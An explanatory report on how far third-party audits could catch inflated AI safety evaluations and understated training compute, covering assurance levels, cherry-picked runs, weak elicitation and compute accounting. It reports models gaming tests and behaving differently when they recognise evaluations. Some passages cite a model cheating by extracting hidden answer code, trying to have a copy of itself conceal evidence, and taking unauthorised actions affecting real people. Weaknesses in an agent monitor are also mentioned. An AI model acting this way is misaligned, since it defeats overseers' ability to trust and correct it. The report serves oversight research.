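| Misalignment risk | Very low in February 2026 | Low by August | Anthropic | Out of date |
| Claude and the early warning threshold | Not crossed | Plausibly crossed | METR | Measured differently |
| Hijacking of a wiki by OpenAI's agents | Nothing | The incident itself | Reuters | Selectively reported |

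None of the figures in the table were invented. Two were selectively reported, one was out of date and four were measured differently. The table leaves out disputed estimates of training compute because the outsiders' numbers are uncertain too. It also leaves out safety reports that came late or never appeared, because they give outsiders no figure to check.

Some of the labels are debatable. Anthropic's incident count and biological risk rating were honest mistakes as far as anyone knows, and "measured differently" is a generous label for an incomplete search. The o3 score could count as selective reporting because OpenAI promoted the higher of two results, though it published both.

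The evidence is better for capability scores than for safety figures, although the table has more rows about safety. For both o3 and Llama 4, someone outside the company tested the released model and got a different result. Among the five safety cases, only the count of break-ins has both an original number and a later one to compare it with, and both came from Anthropic. The others involve a one-word rating, a judgement about a threshold and an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed.

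The absence of known cases of invented figures is not very reassuring. If OpenAI had made up the 2.1% deception rate in its GPT-5 system card, nobody outside the company could have discovered this by repeating the test.

Hardly anyone rechecks developers' safety figures, so the small number of known errors does not show that errors are rare. If, hypothetically, outsiders rechecked one figure in fifty and noticed half of the errors they came across, there would be about a hundred errors for each known one. The real total could be much lower if outsiders tend to check the most suspicious figures. The Japan Pension Service could estimate how many doubtful pensions it was paying because it had visited a random sample of pensioners. Outsiders do not seem to have tried to reproduce a similar random sample of system card results.

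The table is also a poor way to compare companies. Four of the five safety cases concern Anthropic, largely because it rechecked its figures, published the corrections and let METR see confidential data. The Next Web found in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards. A developer that never rechecked its figures and denied outsiders access could have made the same mistakes without appearing in the table.

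## Would a third-party audit catch an inflated safety evaluation?

An audit would probably catch a made-up result. It could also catch a developer that ran a test ten times and published only the best score, if the auditor saw the records of all ten runs. A developer that made little effort to draw out its model's dangerous abilities would be harder to catch, because nothing in its records would be false. The hardest case is a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test, since it may recognise the auditor's tests too.

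A safety evaluation is inflated when it makes a model look safer than it is. The published number is then usually too low, because most safety evaluations measure how well a model does something dangerous or how often it misbehaves.

### What an auditor can see

An auditor who reads only the developer's report can still find weak arguments and missing evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research and development. The argument drew on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR may have found the miscount in unpublished material that Anthropic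 gave it, but a careful reader could probably have raised most of the other objections from the report alone.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this judgment on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. If METR had relied only on what Anthropic presented, it would probably have disagreed.

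An auditor with API access, which lets outside software send prompts to a model, can run its own tests. How much it learns depends on which version of the model the developer provides. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final model, to a "railfree" version that presumably lacked the usual safeguards, and to the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The version without safeguards matters because an auditor who sees only refusals can't tell whether the model is unable to help with a weapon or is just declining to.

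To rerun the developer's own tests, an auditor also needs the original questions, the scaffold and the rules for marking answers. Auditors can learn more from test logs and training records about what happened before the developer wrote its report, such as how many times it ran a test, on which model versions, and which results it left out. Interviews with employees help an auditor work out which records to ask for. "They tell you what you're missing," says Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

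Two years ago most outside testers could only send prompts to a model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was not enough. An auditor who can only send prompts has to guess which ones, out of a practically endless number, will bring out bad behaviour. With the model's weights, the auditor can calculate which inputs are likely to do so, retrain the model slightly to see what its refusals hide, and study what happens inside it as it answers. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see the training data, the code and the results of the developer's internal tests.

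Access has improved much since then. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR (2025) both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended outside review beyond products to AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, both OpenAI and Anthropic promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work on these terms. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and desks.

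OpenAI's version, which began in November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, Von Arx told NPR, and only two seem free to talk to employees at all. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

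### Four levels of assurance

"Audit" can therefore mean anything from a few weeks of prompting a model to months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an auditor's conclusion know how much checking supports it.

| Level | Typical access | What an auditor might conclude | What an auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
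|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Standard tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; samples of training and test logs, compute records, partial access to the model's internals, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the developer's results, and the developer followed its own release rules | Anything outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
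| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model, all relevant staff, and internal messages about safety | The developer has no undisclosed large training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | The developer kept to agreed limits, even supposing that it was trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

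Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible but might become so during 2027 if investment began soon.

The big difference between the levels for catching a false figure is that auditors look for active deception by the company only at AAL-3 and above. At AAL-1 and AAL-2 they assume there is none, though they can find mistakes at both levels and can also find sloppiness and selective reporting at AAL-2.

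The two OpenAI pilots of late 2026 don't fit neatly on the AAL scale. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo Research are to spend four months inside OpenAI, looking at training, tests and internal use, which is about long enough for AAL-2. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to find out how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its makers wanted. Six weeks is AAL-1 length, but examining a company's internal evaluations in its offices is more like AAL-2 work. Neither project comes close to AAL-3, at which auditors can examine anything they like and read internal messages about safety.

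### A made-up number

An auditor can expose an invented result by running the test again. Suppose OpenAI had made up the 2.1% deception rate in its GPT-5 system card, and the true rate was 4.8%, the figure it gave for the older model o3. An auditor could draw a random sample of the conversations, have GPT-5 answer them again, and count the deceptive answers. A sample of 1,000 should contain about 48 instead of 21, a difference far too large to be luck. In a sample of 100, the expected numbers are about 5 and 2, and a model with a true rate of 2.1% would still produce five or more deceptive answers about 6% of the time. A check of only 100 conversations could therefore easily miss an invented figure like this one.

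The auditor would need the conversations, the exact model, its private reasoning and OpenAI's rules for what counts as deception. Brundage and colleagues list reproducing a sample of internal tests among the methods of AAL-2. An auditor at AAL-1 could run a similar test, but a developer could then blame any gap in the results on differences between the tests.

A determined developer could give the auditor easier conversations or a better-behaved model. The auditor can make this harder by choosing the sample itself and by comparing the test logs with records kept for another purpose, such as the computing cluster's usage records. If the developer forged the logs to match its report, comparing the two would not expose the forgery. But forging several sets of records takes more work than typing a false number into a system card, and more employees would have to know about it.

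Sometimes a developer finds the error before the auditor does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while collecting files requested by METR, the company found that its first published count of three break-ins was incomplete. Without METR's request, Anthropic might not have corrected the count.

### The best of several runs

Rerunning a test is less likely to expose a developer that ran it many times and published the most flattering result, because the developer did get that result.

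Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that succeeds at more than 20% of a set of 50 dangerous tasks. The model passes with 10 successes and fails with 11. Its true success rate is 25%, so it ought to fail. But whether it succeeds at a given task is partly luck, and the chance that it gets 10 or fewer in a single run is about 26%. If p is the chance of passing one run, the chance of passing at least one of n independent runs is

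1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.262, a developer testing a model that should fail has a 60% chance of getting at least one passing score in three runs, 78% in five and 95% in ten.

If the developer had to publish the average of the ten runs, the chance of passing would be less than 1%, because luck mostly cancels out over the 500 attempts in those runs.

The example assumes that every task is equally uncertain. But a model may solve some tasks every time and others never, which makes repeated runs vary less. A model that always solved the same 13 tasks and never the other 37 would fail every run. A developer can increase the variation, though, by changing the prompts or testing slightly different versions of the model, as Meta did when it tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4.

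An auditor who reran the test once would have about a three-in-four chance of seeing the model fail. A failure would be grounds for suspicion, but the developer could correctly reply that scores vary from run to run. To settle the matter, the auditor needs test logs and compute records that show how many times the developer ran the test. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to catch this kind of cherry-picking at AAL-2, although auditors at that level see only samples of the logs and could miss a run recorded outside those samples.

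Another precaution, which medical researchers already use for drug trials, takes little effort. Before testing starts, the developer tells the auditor in writing how many runs it will do and how it will combine the scores. If it then leaves an extra run out of its report, it has broken that commitment and can no longer describe the omission as a judgement call.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model to show the most it can do. They can give it better tools, more time and more attempts, or train it briefly on similar tasks. A developer that wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities has little reason to spend another month trying to raise it. Every number it publishes can be accurate and match the logs, even if more elicitation would have produced a higher score.

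The auditor can remedy this by trying harder than the developer did to draw out the model's abilities. To do so, the auditor needs a version of the model without safeguards, permission to retrain it, plenty of computing power, and subject experts, such as biologists for a test about pathogens. According to Brundage and colleagues, an AAL-1 audit can't detect abilities that need sophisticated elicitation.

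If the auditor gets a much higher score in such an attempt, the developer's figure was too low, but getting the same low score doesn't show that the figure was right. The model may lack the ability, or both teams may have missed the right approach, and they can't rule out approaches they didn't think of.

Even experienced testers can lack tasks hard enough to find a model's limits. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what it could not do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. METR concluded that these tasks could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities and that it would have to write harder ones. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement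 on the test results, the trend across earlier models and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

An auditor with access to the logs could also compare how much effort a developer put into different tests. Developers try very hard to get good scores on the benchmarks they advertise. If a company gave its model a hundred attempts and elaborate software for a mathematics test but a single attempt and a plain prompt for a biological weapons test, the auditor would have good reason to distrust the weapons score, even without knowing the correct one.

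### Testing one model and releasing another

The o3 and Llama 4 cases showed how much a score can depend on which version the developer tested. To check whether customers use the version that was tested, an auditor needs access to both. With the model files, the auditor can easily compare a short code calculated from each model's weights, which will differ if even one number has changed. Without the files, the auditor can send both models the same prompts many times and compare how often each answer comes up. Brundage and colleagues include statistical signatures like this among the methods of AAL-2.

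But two systems can run identical weights and pose different risks. Comparing weights would not have revealed that Claude's biological weapons filters were off on the contractor platforms. The auditor has to find every place where the model runs and check which safeguards are on there.

Some of those places are inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported several previously unknown weaknesses in one such control, the system OpenAI used to watch its own AI agents for misbehaviour.

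Developers also update their models often, so a correct finding can be out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state which model version and safeguards each conclusion covers, and want the conclusion to lapse when the developer significantly changes either.

### A model that recognises the test

If a model behaves more safely when its input looks like a test, a developer can test the right model thoroughly, report every run and still publish a misleading figure.

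Current models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. They asked each model up to five questions about whether each transcript came from a test, and scored the transcript by the share of answers pointing to a test. They then calculated each model's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models tested each did better than their company's older ones, so the models of late 2026 are probably better still.

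Part of this skill may be a matter of style. In a separate experiment with six models, all six rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues adjusted their results for this. They also found that questions chosen to suit one model could understate another's ability by up to 0.08, so weak elicitation can also affect measurements of evaluation awareness.

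The researchers in this study asked the models to identify tests, but models sometimes suggest unprompted that they may be in one. Li and colleagues report that in 2025 Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this in up to a third of the runs in one set of tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites roughly 9% of transcripts for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment test. These are minimum figures, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

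The evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) collects the main results. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues tried something similar on open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, and found little or no effect on their answers. Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' awareness of tests directly and found effects that varied in size and direction from model to model.

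An auditor needs to know whether a model that suspects it is being tested behaves better, because it thinks someone is watching, or worse, because it thinks nothing in a simulation is real. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate in that setting could be between about 11% and 35%. It could be much lower in ordinary use, where a model has less reason to think it is in a simulation.

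An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for the pattern of activity that goes with recognising a test, suppress it, and run the test again. If the model then misbehaves more, the original result overstated its safety. Li and colleagues report that several research groups have shown such interventions change how models behave in safety tests. The method needs deeper access than the queries of AAL-1, and the auditor can't be sure of having suppressed all of the model's awareness that it is being tested.

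An auditor can also compare the test results with how the model behaves in real use. METR (2026) relied partly on this in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened them, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour they had missed. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. This evidence is valuable, but it becomes available only after the release that the tests were supposed to inform.

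The contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". Training away misbehaviour could also increase that awareness. *The Evaluation Differential* notes that OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced covert behaviour through training, but that the same training made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests. The paper proposes an audit that ends in a limited claim about the conditions under which a result holds, instead of a score.

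### No agreed measure of safety

When the police got into Sogen Kato's bedroom, they could confirm he was dead without discussing how to define death. There is no agreed definition of a model's safety, so an auditor can have every record and still not know what the correct safety figure is.

For example, METR wanted to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these cheating attempts.

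| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

All three rows come from the same runs of the same model, and METR did not consider any of the numbers robust. More access to logs or staff would not settle which one is right, because the disagreement is about whether a model that steals the answer has shown that it can do the task. For a company worried about hackers, the ability to steal the answer may be the most relevant one. A developer that wanted to look safe could publish 11.3 hours, follow METR's usual rule exactly, and still leave readers with a very incomplete picture.

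Judgements about overall risk are even harder for an auditor to verify. METR disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold after seeing confidential data, and they could have disagreed without either of them hiding or misreading anything.

Auditors do better with narrow claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests building audits around a developer's specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. An auditor can check that a model took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, or that a company's monitoring covers all of its internal agents. "The risk is very low" is a conclusion drawn from many such facts, so an auditor can only check each fact and judge whether the argument is sound, as METR did in March and May.

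A better safety score may not mean that a model is safer. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had noticed the misbehaviour and reported it. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR added that checking whether a model that appears well behaved really is requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing does not provide.

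## Would an audit catch a false training compute figure?

An auditor who could see a developer's training logs and computing bills would probably notice a figure half the true one. A figure 10% too low would be much harder to call false, because two honest engineers can disagree by more than that about the same training run. An auditor who looked only at the runs a developer had declared would also miss any others. Training compute is still easier to audit than safety, once everyone agrees on what to count.

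### Two ways to calculate it

One method starts from the model. A language model learns from text cut into short pieces called tokens. For each token, every parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) takes part in about two operations while the model makes a prediction, and about four more while the training program works out how to improve it. So

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

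Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these models the formula must count only the active parameters. Training a model with 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters on 4 × 10¹³ tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. If later training adds 4.2% more compute, the total passes the threshold, and if it adds 10%, the total is about 1.06 × 10²⁶.

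The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful work. The chips lose much of the rest waiting for data or for each other. At full utilisation, 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, could do 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. They do 9.1 × 10²⁵ at 35% utilisation and 1.04 × 10²⁶ at 40%. The model crosses the 10²⁶ threshold at 38.6%.

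Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, noted that there was no standard way to measure training compute. They did not think the details were critical, because the compute used in large training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error of 10% equals less than a month of growth. The details matter more if a developer can keep improving its models without using much more compute, as Anthropic reports it did in 2026.

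The two methods can give different answers even when nobody has made a mistake. Engineers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Doing this for the whole model adds about two operations per parameter per token, so the chips in the first example would perform 1.28 × 10²⁶ operations, while the formula gives 9.6 × 10²⁵. An auditor who knew the number of chips and the dates but not the arithmetic precision could also be wrong by a factor of two, because an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

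The utilisation figure can also mislead an auditor, because developers usually calculate it by dividing the first formula's answer by what the chips could have done at peak speed. An auditor who puts that percentage into the second formula will get the first answer back, even if it is wrong. The match would prove as little as the match between Japan's pension roll and its resident register. To make the second method independent, the auditor has to measure training speed directly, for example by rerunning part of the training on the same chips.

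### What counts as training

In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) published the most detailed official rules for counting training compute, in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. Under these rules, a provider checking whether its model has crossed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

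| Use of compute | Does it count in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Yes, including data the developer discards |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Earlier models whose weights the developer merges or reuses | Yes |
| Training the larger "teacher" model in distillation | No |
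| Training reward models, which score another model's answers | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Recalculating results to save memory | No |

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards good answers, used to add little to total training compute. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, partly because fine-tuning then usually took about 1% as much compute. The highest figure they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was 14%. They also thought it impractical to remeasure the total after every adjustment.

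This advice is now outdated. In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. DeepSeek used about a fifth as much compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%.

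Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's own data, that the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Counting only pre-training compute would miss much of what made the later models better. California's definition of a frontier model counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, so a developer there cannot leave it out.

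Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. Generating it takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations, since the model only makes predictions and doesn't learn from them. Suppose the developer in the first example uses a larger model, with 10¹² active parameters, to generate 10¹³ tokens and keeps the best tenth. Generating all of them took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which brings the total to 1.16 × 10²⁶. If the developer counts only the tokens it kept, the total is 9.8 × 10²⁵. Under the EU rule, the first total is correct. California's definition does not mention synthetic data, so a developer and the state's attorney general could defend totals on opposite sides of the threshold.

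*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected that counting the compute used for synthetic data was technically infeasible. Counting it may be awkward, particularly when several teams produced the data over a year for different purposes. But the same paper supported compute as a practical measure because providers must track it anyway, for instance to work out how much energy they use. A company that can measure the energy its chips consume can presumably also record which jobs generated training data. The compute involved can be large, about 25% of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case.

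The exception for distillation leaves the widest gap. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher" model, which takes much less compute than learning the same things from scratch. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the compute. A developer could train a teacher with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, keep it internal, and release a student that used 5 × 10²⁵. The student's figure would be accurate and half the American threshold.

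The EU guidelines also let a provider use any method that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU threshold, without breaking the measurement rule. Any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10²⁴ has this problem.

Providers have to document their assumptions and uncertainties, and an auditor can learn more from these notes than from the total. If a company assumed 40% utilisation for nine models and 35% for the tenth, and the tenth came out just below a threshold, the auditor would have good reason to ask why the assumption changed.

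### Why the figure is likely to be too low

A developer has the most to gain from understating its training compute when the true figure is just above a legal threshold. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a developer that reports 1.05 × 10²⁶ takes on duties that it would avoid by reporting 0.95 × 10²⁶. Overstating the figure to land just above the threshold brings little legal benefit, but further from the threshold a company may be tempted to overstate so that investors think it has trained a very large model.

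Suppose a developer used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to report 0.9 × 10²⁶. On the 100,000 chips above, at 40% utilisation, the run took about 35 days. The developer could leave the last nine days out of its calculation, put utilisation at 30%, or classify a quarter of the run as an experiment and exclude it.

An auditor with the logs would catch the missing nine days, because the logs show when training stopped. The false utilisation figure is harder to spot from a summary, but the auditor could disprove it with the number of tokens the cluster processed per second. Whether the "experiment" counts towards the total depends on what the developer did with the weights. If it used them in the finished model, the EU rules count the compute that produced them. If it threw them away, it may be right to leave that compute out.

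Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, suggested counting everything that directly updates the released model unless a specific exception applies. This is a sensible default for an auditor too, since the developer must then justify each omission. They admitted that they had little information. Of the companies that had released reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it had divided its compute.

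### Anthropic's figure and the outside estimates

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a rare disclosure about the company's training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

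The next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, quoted Anthropic's further remark that in many cases the models had used "considerably less". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, had also clarified that the total included reinforcement learning and other post-training. It is not clear whether the total included synthetic data. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and thought the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, had used more.

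Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and revised the guess after Anthropic's statement. Nesov's estimates start partly from what it costs Anthropic to serve a model to customers, which gives a rough idea of its size. The old guess assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them. The new one assumes 450 billion and 60. With the first formula, these give

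6 × 120 × (6.5 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶

6 × 60 × (4.5 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵

An error in the number of parameters affects the compute estimate twice, because a larger model also needs more training tokens. Nesov also now suspects that Anthropic trained in 16-bit rather than 8-bit arithmetic, and that utilisation was about 40% instead of 60 to 70%.

Both sets of assumptions looked reasonable to a well-informed outsider, but they put the same model on opposite sides of the threshold. Nesov was right to change the estimate, but the change means that the new one is no longer independent evidence for Anthropic's statement and shows only that a figure below 10²⁶ is possible. Someone trying to prove the statement false would have had no firm evidence to use.

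Epoch AI keeps the best-known public database of training compute. Its totals include pre-training and post-training but leave out extras such as synthetic data. If McCandlish's description is complete, Anthropic counted roughly the same things, so different counting rules would not explain why outside estimates were too high. The estimators must instead have assumed too many parameters, tokens or chips.

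Anyone checking a training compute figure often has little information to work with. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023. The first model in Epoch's database above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated that there were about two public models above 10²⁶ FLOP in April 2025.

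Anthropic's statement makes Epoch's conservative scenario look more likely, at least if other developers have found similar savings. Epoch's median scenario assumed that the compute of the largest runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year, but a company that gets its improvements from algorithms does not have to increase its compute that fast. The statement does not refute Epoch's projection, which covers the whole industry and counts only models that began with a new training run.

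Anthropic has an interest in the matter, because the main duties in California's law don't apply to models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, and because Kaplan was arguing that compute and pre-training results are poor measures of capability. Neither is a strong reason to doubt the statement. Anthropic was publishing system cards before any law required them, and dozens of its employees must know roughly how large the training runs were.

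A fairly small audit could settle the question. For each model, an auditor with access would need the number of active parameters, the number of tokens in each stage of training, the chip-hours, and a note of what the total includes. Anthropic would not have to publish any model's size. The auditor could name the models and state whether each was above or below 10²⁶, with and without synthetic data. The METR staff already working inside Anthropic would be well placed to do this, if the company agreed to add it to their work.

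### Bills, chips, power and logs

A developer writes its own training logs, but a large training run also leaves records with other companies. The cloud provider has bills for the chips it rented out, the chip maker has a record of their sale, and the electricity supplier has meter readings. Heim and Koessler listed this as one advantage of compute thresholds, because a cloud provider could confirm how much compute a customer had used without learning how the customer's model works.

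A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on the chips in the earlier example, at 40% utilisation. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. Few companies could hide that much spending in their accounts, but the largest developers could. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill was almost $10 billion for the three months to September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At $2 an hour, this would buy about 5 billion chip-hours, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would use 1.4% of them.

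An auditor would therefore have to account for more than 98% of the company's chip-hours that quarter to rule out a secret run of that size from the bills. The auditor would have to find about 21 million chip-hours, or 0.4% of the quarter's total, to tell a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ from one of 0.9 × 10²⁶. Most of the rest goes into serving customers and research, and the software that assigns jobs to chips records this work automatically. So the task is possible, but the auditor would need the full job records, because a bill alone would be little help.

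Chip purchases limit how much training compute a company can use. With 5,000 of the same chips, a developer could reach only 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, even if every chip ran at peak speed the whole time. For a small company, this is close to proof that a training run stayed below 10²⁶. A company with 100,000 chips could fit about a dozen runs of 10²⁶ into a year at 40% utilisation, so an auditor could learn almost nothing about any one run from the number of chips. A developer can also rent chips or borrow them from a partner, and its purchase records would not show these.

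Electricity records have a similar limitation. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and the cooling, the 100,000 chips draw about 140 megawatts and use about 100 gigawatt-hours over the 30 days. The power company would notice a load that large, but the meter reading would be much the same if the chips had spent the month answering customers' questions. An auditor also could not reliably use the reading to tell 35% utilisation from 40%. Power readings are most useful for finding a data centre that the developer has not mentioned.

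The training logs hold the most detail and are also the easiest records for a developer to alter. They normally show how many tokens the model processed at each step, how well it was performing, and when the program saved a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. An auditor can count the parameters in the checkpoints, multiply the steps by the tokens per step, and apply the first formula. The auditor can then compare the dates and chips in the logs with the cloud provider's bill. For a false total to pass these checks, the developer would have to alter the logs, checkpoints and job records consistently, and then persuade the cloud provider to change its bill.

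This protection disappears when the developer is its own cloud provider, as Google is, and is weaker when the provider is a large investor in the developer. In those cases the auditor may have to rely on chip deliveries and meter readings, which come from outside but show much less.

Erben and colleagues distinguished checking a declared amount of compute from showing that there were no undeclared runs. For the first, they considered comparing the two methods of calculation. They also discussed protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. Whistleblowers are particularly valuable here because a compute figure is easy for an employee to understand. The person who ran the cluster knows whether training stopped in March or April, whereas an engineer may be unsure whether a biological weapons test was hard enough.

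### Proposals for stronger checks

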